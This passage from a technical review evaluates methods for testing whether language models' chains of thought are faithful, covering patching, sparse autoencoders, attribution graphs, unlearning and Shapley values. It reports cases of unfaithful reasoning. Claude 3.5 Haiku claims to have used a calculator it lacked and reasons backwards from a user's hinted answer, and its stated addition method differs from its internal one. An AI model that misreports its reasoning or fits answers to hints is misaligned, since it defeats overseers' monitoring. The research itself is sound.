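The positions where patching worked best also fit this explanation. States from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time in Llama, compared with 19.2% for the results of calculations and 13.2% for the numbers that went into them. States from the first quarter of the chain succeeded more often than states from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%). If the patches mainly contained worked-out results, one would expect the reverse. The researchers instead conclude that words such as verbs carry richer information about the task. Patching in states from chains for other questions would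 help to decide between these explanations, because those states could start the model reasoning without containing anything about the problem.

One of the rescued questions is how long 720 grams of food will last three cats, each fed 60 grams twice a day. The original chain left out the number of cats and ended with the answer 6 days. The researchers took the state at the word "need", the 13th token of that chain, and patched it into the direct-answer run. The model then divided 720 by 3 × 120 and answered 2. The model could have taken the number of cats from the question, which was in the prompt in both runs.

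Even a state that contains the right answer may not affect the model's answer in the original run. Suppose a model has worked out that the triangle's perimeter is 30 cm by the time it writes "hypotenuse", but then adds the sides wrongly and answers 32. Moving that state into another run might well produce 30, even though the original run produced 32.

A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the patches to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the chain's states produced the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. For each question, the researchers averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that had not, and turned the last state of the direct-answer prompt toward the resulting direction. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. With a written chain, Llama reached 69% and wrote ten times as many tokens.

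However, the method needs the answer key to sort the states. If the right answer to a question is "yes", the states that worked are those that make the model say "yes", and their average may do little more than push it towards that word. School maths problems have no fixed options to push towards, and on these Llama wrote out short calculations and did about as well as with its chain. But when the researchers used one averaged direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%. Training a model to predict the direction from the prompt didn't help either. The experiment shows that a direction that works exists for most questions, but not that the model could have found it without the chain.

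### Many tokens patched into one position

In sequential patching, Dura and colleagues combine attention-head outputs from many tokens of a chain, but they change the receiving run in only one place, just before the answer.

They measured success by how similar the model's next-token probabilities became to those of the run with a chain. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two:

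> JSD = ½ D_KL(patched ‖ average) + ½ D_KL(chain ‖ average)

The measure is 0 when the two sets are identical and at most about 0.69. On 32 short maths problems, patching Qwen2.5-0.5B lowered it from 0.387 to 0.242. The researchers had picked the heads that lowered it most on each problem, so some improvement was likely. But random vectors that went through a similar selection did not reproduce the improvement.

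Even with a chain, the model solved only 21 of the 32 problems. The patch moves the model's prediction closer to the one it makes with the chain, even when that prediction is wrong, so a lower JSD doesn't mean a better answer. The comparison also covers only the first token of the answer.

Dura and colleagues then switched off the selected heads while the model wrote its chain. The number of right answers fell from 21 to 0, whereas switching off random heads reduced it only to 12. Switching off the selected heads also cut the number of bare sums, such as "14 + 312 =", that the model got right from 11 to 3. The model evidently needs these heads for arithmetic in general and for keeping its text coherent, so the experiment doesn't show which written steps the answer depended on.

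Influence can also pass through tokens that have no meaning. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* examined moral dilemmas in which the user suggests that the person describing the situation is in the wrong. Gemma-4-E4B-it acknowledged the suggestion in as few as 4 of 500 responses. Patching showed that much of the suggestion's effect passed through the words of the question and through "filler" tokens such as spaces and line breaks. Patching only the meaningful words of a chain would miss that part of the effect.

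### Why the scores do not rank models

A high score means something different in each experiment.

| Experiment | Where the inserted states come from | What counts as success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* | The same problem with one fact changed | One predicted wrong answer | 11.3% at random positions |
| Sathyanarayanan and colleagues | A prompt without a chain | The answer loses more probability than under the control | Damage at random tokens |
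| *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* | A chain for the same question | The right answer | 8.7% or 19.8% without a patch |
| Dura and colleagues | Many tokens of a chain for the same question | Probabilities closer to those with a chain | JSD of 0.387 without a patch |

The tasks differ just as much. A model can't know facts about invented names from training, and writing down intermediate results can help it keep track of six successive lookups. It can name the country whose capital is Paris without writing anything. A model might therefore depend on its written steps for the first task but not the second, and both findings would be correct.

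Two of these measures could rank the same models in opposite orders. A model that works out the whole answer before it starts writing and never uses its chain would do badly on the lookup test, because swapping a name in the chain would not change its answer. But the states of its chain might all contain the finished answer, and patching almost any of them into a direct-answer run could correct that run's answer. A model that builds its answer step by step and uses each written step would do well on the lookup test, but its early states could not contain an answer it had not yet reached.

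## What do tests on internal features and on the weights add?

Patching the state at a written 13 replaces everything in the residual stream at that position. Besides the number, the donor's state may encode the kind of problem, the length of a leg or a finished perimeter. To separate these, some researchers split a state into features and change only a few of them. Others change the model's weights so that it can't make up for a missing step by recalling the same fact.

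### Splitting a state into features

A *feature* is a pattern of internal activity that ideally stands for one thing a person could name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". A model represents far more of these than a state has numbers, so the patterns overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to pull them apart. It turns a state r into a much longer list a of feature strengths, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list:

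> a = f( W₁ · r + b₁ )
>
> rebuilt state = W₂ · a + b₂

The W and b terms are learned, and f sets weak values to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy of the state and discourages using many features at once. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B turns a state of 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 possible features, of which about 105 are active at a time. A tester removes a feature by subtracting its contribution from the state.

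A *transcoder* has a similar design but imitates a computation instead of copying a state. It replaces the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each token position separately. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature adds to features in later layers. An *attribution graph* maps these contributions for one output token, from the words of the prompt through the features to the output.

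Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, plus a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Like whole-state patching, this is an interchange intervention, but it changes only one idea in the model's internal state.

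The graph describes an imperfect substitute for the model. "Error nodes" make up the difference between the two, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The substitute also copies the original model's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word over another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model. Their procedure holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer has to match the graph. Changes in the model's output are therefore better evidence.

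### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described only the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

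The model gave this account after it had answered, in reply to a second question, so the example is more about how a model describes its own method than about a chain of thought that leads to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues checked that the same features produced the 95 in that conversation.

The researchers also tested the last-digit feature on a different prompt, an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model has to add the volume number to a year ending in 9. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The feature evidently adds last digits in the real model, including in contexts other than plain sums.

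### Working backwards from a hint

In the trigonometry example, the model does write out reasoning before its answer. The task is to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but the model can't compute such a cosine directly. Without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method could have missed one.

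In another version, the user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 4 from the hint and the 5 from the upcoming multiplication both fed a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8, so the model computed the cosine from the user's answer.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Suppressing the feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8, or the one that promotes writing an 8, made a value beginning with 8 less likely. The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer, and the chain ended at the suggestion each time. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph traced the model's value to the square root of 64. When the suggestion changed in that problem, the model sometimes revisited its work but always finished with the right answer.

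A text edit would probably show that the answer depends on the written 0.8, because the model goes on to multiply it by 5. A hint test would show that the user's 4 influenced the answer. The graph also shows how the 4 and the 0.8 are connected, by tracing where the 0.8 came from. But it doesn't show why the model used the hint at all, since that depends on attention. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

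### Predicting errors from a step's graph

Zhao and colleagues used attribution graphs to build an automatic check on single steps. They replaced the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B with transcoders and drew a graph for each step the model wrote. They kept the most influential parts of each graph and reduced them to statistics, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

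The table compares the graph classifier's AUROC with those of the best competing method that used only output probabilities and the best that used internal activations. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the graph classifier wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of errors.

| Steps from | Output probabilities | Activations | Graph classifier | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
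| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Synthetic arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 37% |
| School maths problems | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 80% |

The graph classifier outperforms the other methods on every kind of task, but outside synthetic arithmetic it can catch nearly all errors only by also flagging most of the correct steps. It also needs separate training for each kind of task. After training on synthetic arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on school maths, below the best untrained method. After training on school maths, it scored 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than guessing.

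Zhao and colleagues then repaired two errors, each by changing a single feature. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the early multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a strongly active feature associated with multiplying. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They repaired the other error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

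The feature clearly affected which operation came next. But it was in the last layer, where hardly any computation remains, so switching it off may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. Two repairs are also too few to show how often the classifier's warnings lead to a feature worth changing.

These results concern only whether a step is correct, not whether the model used it. The method also needs a transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every step, and Zhao and colleagues call it too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier.

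### Swapping features between runs

A more direct test is to move features from a run with a chain into a run without one. Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, using school maths problems and two small, old open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They trained one sparse autoencoder on each kind of run, swapped in the features that differed most and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The swap raised the probability in the larger model, but its effect in the smaller one was unreliable and often negative.

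The "chain" in this experiment was a prompt containing three worked examples. The researchers took the state at the last token of the input, apparently before the model had written any reasoning about the problem. The swap therefore tests the effect of the prompt format more than that of a written step.

Their control gives another reason to doubt the result. In the larger model, randomly picked features often did better than the top-ranked ones. In one comparison, the gain was 4.3 with random features and 1.2 with top-ranked ones. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer became about 74 times as probable with the random features and 3 times as probable with the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many features. But they describe drawing the random features from the whole dictionary, where most features are inactive in both runs,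 and swapping those features between runs should do nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the gain came from rebuilding the state, since an autoencoder's copy is never exact. Rebuilding the state without swapping anything would test this. Exchanging feature strengths between the two autoencoders also has no clear meaning. The researchers trained them separately, so the 500th feature in one has no connection to the 500th in the other.

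### Removing the features that two runs share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, make that last objection and use a single autoencoder for both runs at each layer. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one run the model answers directly, and in the other it answers after reading its own chain. They keep only questions on which the two answers agree. At the position where the model is about to answer, they find the features active in both runs, remove them from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

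> Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

They take a large fall as evidence that the chain is faithful. The table shows their results on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, averaged over layers. For comparison, they removed random features that were active only in the direct run. In a separate test, they removed the strongest features in the direct run, matching the number of shared features.

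| Model | Shared features | Random unshared features | Strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the shared features clearly matter more than the unshared ones. The control fails for Llama, which had about 13.5 shared features on an average question but only 5.2 that were active in the direct run alone, so the control could not remove equally many. Removing those few still had more than half the effect of removing the shared ones.

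The large effects may have another explanation. The last column shows that picking features by strength, without looking at the chain, gives almost the same numbers. Wang and colleagues answer that shared features do nearly as well "despite not being chosen for magnitude", and that unshared features had little effect even when the total size of the change was matched. But the strongest features and the shared features are probably mostly the same. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether a feature matters because the chain also activates it or because it is strong.

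They also checked whether the shared features merely encode the answer's letter. They left in place the features that respond to a bare "A", "B", "C" or "D", and the effect hardly changed. This rules out features for the letter as text, but the check could miss a feature meaning "option B is right", which might not respond to a letter on its own. In another check, they left in place the features that appeared on more than 90% of questions. The effect was unchanged for both Qwen models, but only 30% of it remained for Llama on logic puzzles.

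The main problem, which better controls would not solve, is that the test can give a chain a high faithfulness score because the model does not use it. Suppose a model works out the answer from the question alone. Its state at the answer position will be much the same in both runs, so the runs will share nearly all their features. Removing those features will destroy the answer, and the chain will get a high score.

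The scores across tasks fit this worry. They were highest on ARC-Easy, although Lanham and colleagues found in truncation tests that chains matter least on easy science questions. They were lowest on school maths, at 0.04 to 0.17, partly because the probability of a direct answer can fall less when the model is already unsure of it. Wang and colleagues say they measure whether two runs reuse the same features and do not claim to settle whether chains are faithful. On that narrower reading, their results show that a chain and a direct answer often activate the same influential features.

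### Unlearning what a step says

Deleting a written 13 does not delete what the model knows by heart about 5-12-13 triangles. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the knowledge itself:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a chain and again without one. The testers keep the question only if the answers agree.
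2. They split the chain into sentences and pick one. Over five rounds of training, they make its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable. They change only one weight matrix in each MLP, where earlier research located stored facts.
3. During this training, a penalty keeps the model's predictions on four steps from other chains close to what they were.
4. They ask the altered model the question again, without a chain, and see whether its answer has changed.
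5. They return to the original weights and repeat the process for the next sentence.

They check what the training did before they treat a changed answer as evidence. *Efficacy* is the relative fall in the probability of the unlearned step, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 gives (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 40%. *Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset whose answers stay the same. They also measure general knowledge with the MMLU exam questions, and scores barely changed.

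The results for OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, are typical of the method's best results. A chain counts as faithful here if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

| Model | Chains counted as faithful | Single steps that changed the answer | Other questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 32% | 2.4% |
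| Phi-3-mini | 46% | 21% | 0.6% |

Across the four datasets, the share of faithful chains ranged from 22% to 71%. Tutek and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the training may fail to remove the knowledge or the model may reach the same answer another way.

They also inserted mistakes into the written steps, and on most datasets this changed fewer answers than unlearning did. They conclude that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. However, they left the sentences after the mistake unchanged, including any last line that states the answer.

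### Collateral damage

The lower-bound claim assumes that an answer changes only because the model has lost the content of the step. Training that weakens one sentence can also cause other damage, which grows with the strength of the training. Tutek and colleagues tried several strengths on 30 questions from each dataset. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA.

| Fall in the step's probability | Other answers that changed | Chains counted as faithful |
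|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | 10% |
| 39% | 5% | 33% |
| 70% | 21% | 87% |
| 81% | 41% | 97% |

Tutek and colleagues found the same close link between efficacy and faithfulness across their models and datasets, with a correlation above 0.9. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. Damage to the model would produce the same link, since a model that gets 41% of unrelated answers wrong or different would probably also change the answer under test. For their main results, they chose the strongest training that left about 95% of other answers unchanged.

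At that strength, unlearning a step from a question's own chain changed the answer to that question several times as often as it changed answers to other questions. Random damage therefore can't explain most of the effect. But the other questions usually concern other topics, and unlearning a sentence probably does the most damage to what the model knows about related topics. A stricter control would unlearn a true sentence on the same topic that the model had not written in its chain. If that changed the answer just as often, the chain would have no special connection to the answer.

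In a further check, the altered models wrote new chains, and GPT-4o-mini judged that 67% to 94% of these supported a different answer from the old ones. The researchers had selected cases in which the answer changed both with and without a chain, so one would expect the new chains to support a different answer.

The altered model also answers without a chain in its input. A changed answer is therefore evidence that the knowledge expressed in a step supports the model's direct answer, which Tutek and colleagues call parametric faithfulness, but not that the model read and used the written sentence. Zaman and Srivastava's 32 changed answers out of 34 came from this test, so the same limit applies to them.

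Unlearning also does not block every way of recovering a step. The model can still calculate the hypotenuse from the 5 and the 12 in the question, and removing that ability would mean removing much of its arithmetic. Tutek and colleagues chose language questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

### Short chains and small models

| Study | Largest model tested | What one test covers |
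|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One output token |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One step |
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | The last token of a prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | The answer position at one layer |
| Tutek and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One sentence of a chain with about eight |

Measuring Δp is the fastest of these tests, but it gives the least information about individual steps. Wang and colleagues report that one measurement takes about 15 seconds, while the unlearning test takes about 25 minutes per question on Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly three minutes for each sentence of an eight-sentence chain. At that rate, testing one of the 144-sentence chains in *Thought Anchors* would take more than seven hours.

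Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because each graph explains a single output token and those chains averaged 4,208 tokens. Wang and colleagues describe a newer method by Shen, Tan and others that traces only the informative tokens in each sentence, but the work still grows with the length of the chain. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, is the only commercial model in the table, and its developer ran the study.

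## Can a test change the mechanism it is meant to measure?

Redundancy can hide a step's influence. If the triangle chain contains both "The hypotenuse is 13 cm" and "This is a 5-12-13 triangle", and the model can reach 30 from either one, deleting one sentence doesn't change the answer (an effect of 0), but deleting both does (an effect of 1).

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, takes such cases into account. The tester starts with every step missing, puts the steps back one at a time and credits each with the change it makes. The value is the average credit over all possible orders:

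> Shapley value of step i = average of [ v(steps already back, plus i) − v(steps already back) ]

The value of v is 1 if the model answers 30 with only those steps present, and 0 otherwise. Whichever sentence is put back first restores the answer and gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each sentence is first in one of the two orders, so its average credit is ½.

Two sentences also get ½ each if the answer depends on having both, because the credit goes to whichever sentence the tester restores second. The tester can distinguish this case from redundancy by also reporting the effect of deleting each sentence alone, which is 0 if the sentences are redundant and 1 if the answer depends on both.

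Leo Gao (2023), in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, proposed using Shapley values to measure the influence of the numbers in a chain. Gao replaced different combinations of numbers with underscores and recorded how the probability of each later number changed. If a model uses the most common of three earlier values, changing one has little effect, but the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit.

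Testing every combination of n steps takes 2ⁿ runs, so ten steps need 1,024 runs, thirty need over a billion, and a 144-sentence chain would need about 2 × 10⁴³. Testers can sample random orders of the steps instead. For a 144-sentence chain, 100 orders take about 14,400 runs, each on half of the text on average. The total is about 30 million tokens, as many as resampling takes, but the model only has to read them. *SalaMAnder*, by Xin, Shen and colleagues, uses stratified sampling to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values of mathematical expressions. Wei and colleagues delete one step at a time, which takes far less computation but fails when steps are redundant.

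Computing Shapley values also requires running the model on text it would never write, such as a reasoning chain with half its numbers blank. Gao warns that the model may then behave differently from usual.

### Does the model notice the edit?

In another experiment, Gao changed one random number in GPT-4's solutions to school maths problems by up to 3 and had the model rewrite everything after it. The final answer stayed right 68% of the time. On problems that GPT-4 got wrong without a chain, the figure was 65%. Writing a chain evidently helped the model on those problems, so a correct answer after the edit is poor evidence that it ignored the chain. A reader of Gao's post suggested that the model may treat the wrong number as a typo and continue with the number it expected.

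Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested a similar idea on gpt-oss-20b, which they had add pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose a task that the model might be able to do without writing anything, so that it was an open question whether it used its steps. They made 256 chains by putting different numbers into one template based on the model's usual style. For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then continues:

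> 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

One experiment changed a single number and tested whether the model's next result matched the change. For example, a model that uses the edited number should write 641 after "611 + 30 =". The model wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time, averaged across five kinds of step.

At the step that only repeats the finished sum, the model copied the edited number about half the time. Kang and colleagues infer that in the other half it had reached its answer independently of the chain. But "541 + 5" was still in the text, so the model could also have redone the last addition.

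When the model could continue freely, it usually reacted to the edit. Two people labelled a sample of 60 continuations. In 73.3% of them, the model openly corrected the error, and in another 10% it added a step that cancelled the error out. For instance, after an edit put 500 where the chain should have had 100, the model subtracted 325 and arrived at the right sum. Only 3.3% of the continuations carried the error through to the final answer.

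These reactions suggest two explanations for the 39.3%. The model may not use many of the steps in normal runs, or it may normally use them but avoid a number that looks wrong. To find out which, Kang and colleagues examined the model's internals at the second addition, "511 + 30 = 541". Editing the 511 there produced the predicted sum only 21.1% of the time.

Kang and colleagues first patched the edited number's internal state one layer at a time, using states from donor runs in which that number was correct. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted sum, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original sum unchanged. They suggest that the early layers mark an edited number as suspect, so a patch after layer 4 replaces the marked state with an unmarked one. By layer 20, the answer may already be fixed. Patching every layer up to a chosen one gave a similar pattern,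 which suggests that the mark is in the residual stream at the number's position.

### Forcing the model to read as usual

The next experiment controlled the model's attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one. Kang and colleagues recorded the patterns from 20 other addition problems, once with normal chains and once with edited ones. They then imposed these patterns on the model while it processed the 256 edited chains.

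| Attention pattern | Sum fits the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Taken from normal runs | 73.3% |
| Taken from edited runs | 14.7% |

The model usually used the edited number when it kept its normal reading pattern. Kang and colleagues infer that the model normally relies on the written number, but that when the number is edited, it detects the change and attends elsewhere. A test that only edits the text would therefore underestimate how much the step matters in a normal run.

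The third row controls for the possibility that forcing any fixed pattern on a model disrupts it and so makes it follow whatever number it reads. Patterns from edited runs left the rate at about the level of free attention, so fixing the pattern doesn't by itself explain the rise to 73.3%. Taking the patterns from other problems, rather than from each edited run's own normal run, let the researchers compare normal and edited patterns while keeping the disturbance from the transfer the same.

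The control can't show that the model behaves normally in this condition. An edited number never occurs with normal attention when the model runs without intervention, and the forced pattern may prevent comparisons the model would usually make. Kang and colleagues also found anomalies at other steps. At the step that repeats the finished sum, both forced patterns lowered the rate below its level under free attention. The researchers suspect that transferring attention damages the model's mechanisms there.

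The signal that marks a number as suspect is also unclear. Subtracting a direction that earlier research had linked to backtracking raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and normal states was barely aligned with that direction, so the model probably doesn't mark edits simply by adding it.

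The most convincing result does not require access to the model's internal states. The number 511 appears twice in a row, first as the result of one addition and then as the start of the next. Kang and colleagues edited each copy alone, then both together.

| Edited copy of 511 | Next sum fits the edit |
|---|---|
| First | 9.4% |
| Second | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies agreed, the model followed the edit every time, even though the chain now contained the false statement "111 + 400 = 611". With each edit treated as a contributor, the Shapley values are 0.44 for the first copy and 0.56 for the second. The same thing happened with the finished sum, which the chain repeats twice between the last addition and the answer. Editing only the second repetition never changed the answer, while editing both changed it to the edited value 99.2% of the time.

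These results come from a single easy task, and Kang and colleagues standardised the chains instead of using them exactly as the model wrote them. The effect was also strongest at the second addition, the step they examined most closely. A smaller DeepSeek model followed edits much more often, which they attribute to its training on maths. In gpt-oss-20b, the predicted and original numbers often both had substantial probability at the same point. The model may therefore use a step to some degree, which a count of its most likely outputs can't fully describe.

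### Backups inside the network

A network can also compensate when a tester changes only its internal states. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla type as it completed 1,209 factual statements. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then supported the original answer more strongly. Some late MLPs, which normally make the leading answer less likely, also suppressed it less.

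For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer normally adds 2 to the answer's logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. A tester can detect this by comparing the layer's direct contribution in the undisturbed run with the total effect of removing it. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, was one earlier explanation for such backups, but it can't be the only cause because this model was trained without it.

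The compensation in gpt-oss-20b differs because one wrong digit in the text can trigger it. It also changes which written steps the answer depends on, and therefore whether the chain is a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy to distinguish two kinds of redundancy. In *overdetermination*, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Backups inside a network are an example of preemption.

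Mueller says that in a case of preemption, removing a single cause would reveal that Suzy's rock broke the bottle. This holds only if the backup is incomplete, as with the 70% backup in the Chinchilla model. If Billy's rock would always break the bottle in the absence of Suzy's, the bottle still breaks when Suzy's rock is removed, so the test doesn't reveal its effect.

Mueller recommends testing sets of components, and activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since separate contributions usually add up and remain detectable. The two copies of 511 could be an example, but they may instead be a case of preemption. Kang and colleagues think that when the copies disagree, the model mostly uses a third source, the numbers in the question.

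Mueller discusses a second problem, which is that even if one step affects the next and that step affects a third, the first may not affect the third. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, changing 13 to 14 can cause the model to write "Wait, the square root of 169 is 13", and that correction can cause it to answer 30, although it would have answered 30 without the edit.

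### Patches that open an unused route

So far, the errors have been *false negatives*, in which a test misses an influence that exists in normal runs. A *false positive* is the reverse, where the test itself creates the influence. This can happen when a tester patches only one direction within an internal state, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three internal numbers and then returns x:

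> internal state = (x, 0, x)
>
> output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0 unless patched. Suppose the original input is 1 and the donor's is 5. The tester patches along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The donor differs in the first number, and the patch spreads this difference over both, so the state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's input. The network therefore appears to store its input along the patched direction, although the patch did not change the third number.

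They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, with 100% meaning that no preference remained on average. Replacing the whole internal state of one MLP slightly strengthened the preference (−8%). Patching a single direction within that state, trained to have a large effect, removed 46.7%. When they dropped the part of that direction that had no connection to the output, patching it removed only 13.5%.

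Learned directions in the residual stream did better. The best one removed 140.7%, and still 127.5% after the same check. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this error.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's normal activity also varies in directions that don't affect the output, so a genuine direction may include a disconnected part and fail the check. In the three-number network, they apply the check to the third number, which does carry the input. After they remove the disconnected part, only 20% of the effect remains, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

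However, the 20% results from the length of the vector. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened vector in this calculation. They say that rescaling it to length 1, as the code for the GPT-2 experiment does, would make the result worse. In fact, it restores the full effect:

> rescaled direction = (0, 0.894, 0.447)
>
> patched state = (1, 1.6, 1.8)
>
> output = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5

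The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects the output. The example therefore can't show whether the check is reliable in a larger network.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The direction that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components contribute to the same decision. Wu and colleagues criticise a separate experiment on factual recall for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may have learned only to produce that particular answer.

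Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. By this reasoning, the rest of the GPT-2 state contributed roughly −8% − 46.7% ≈ −55%.

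Training can favour such parts because it usually rewards a larger effect. In one small model, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Training the direction to match the effect of the full input change removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore not strong evidence until the tester has also patched the whole state at the same place. Many patches on written steps avoid this problem because they replace whole states, but tests that push a state along a probe's direction still have it.

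### States outside the normal range

A patch can also mislead by producing a state that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1. A tester takes the first coordinate from a state at (1, 0) and the second from a state at (0, 1). The combined state, (1, 1), lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The researchers also found that three common methods, including rebuilding a state with a sparse autoencoder, moved states away from their normal distribution.

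Such a shift is harmless if it changes only directions that don't affect the rest of the network. To show a case where it isn't harmless, Grant and colleagues built a small network that separates two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B state made the network classify it as A. For one of the two B inputs, however, the new classification depended entirely on a unit that is inactive for every normal input of either class. A tester would have seen the predicted result, even though it came from a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

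A patch may also leave the output unchanged in one context but change it in another. In an extended version of the network, the patched state still gave class A when a context value was below 0.75, but gave class C when it was above 0.75. Without the patch, class C would have required a value of at least 1.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states are from normal ones and repeating the test in different contexts. They also trained patches with a penalty for unusual states. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the states closer to normal without reducing the success rate. But they warn that this only lowers the risk of activating a hidden route, because even a slightly unusual state may activate one.

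### Matching the check to the error

| Error | Cause | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | Another step supplies the same content | Edit or delete several steps together | Sources outside the chosen set |
| False negative | Other components compensate | Compare the direct contribution in a normal run with the total effect of removal | Influence that passes through other token positions |
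| False negative | The model detects the edit | Edit every copy consistently, or force normal attention and compare with attention from edited runs | Disruption caused by the forced attention |
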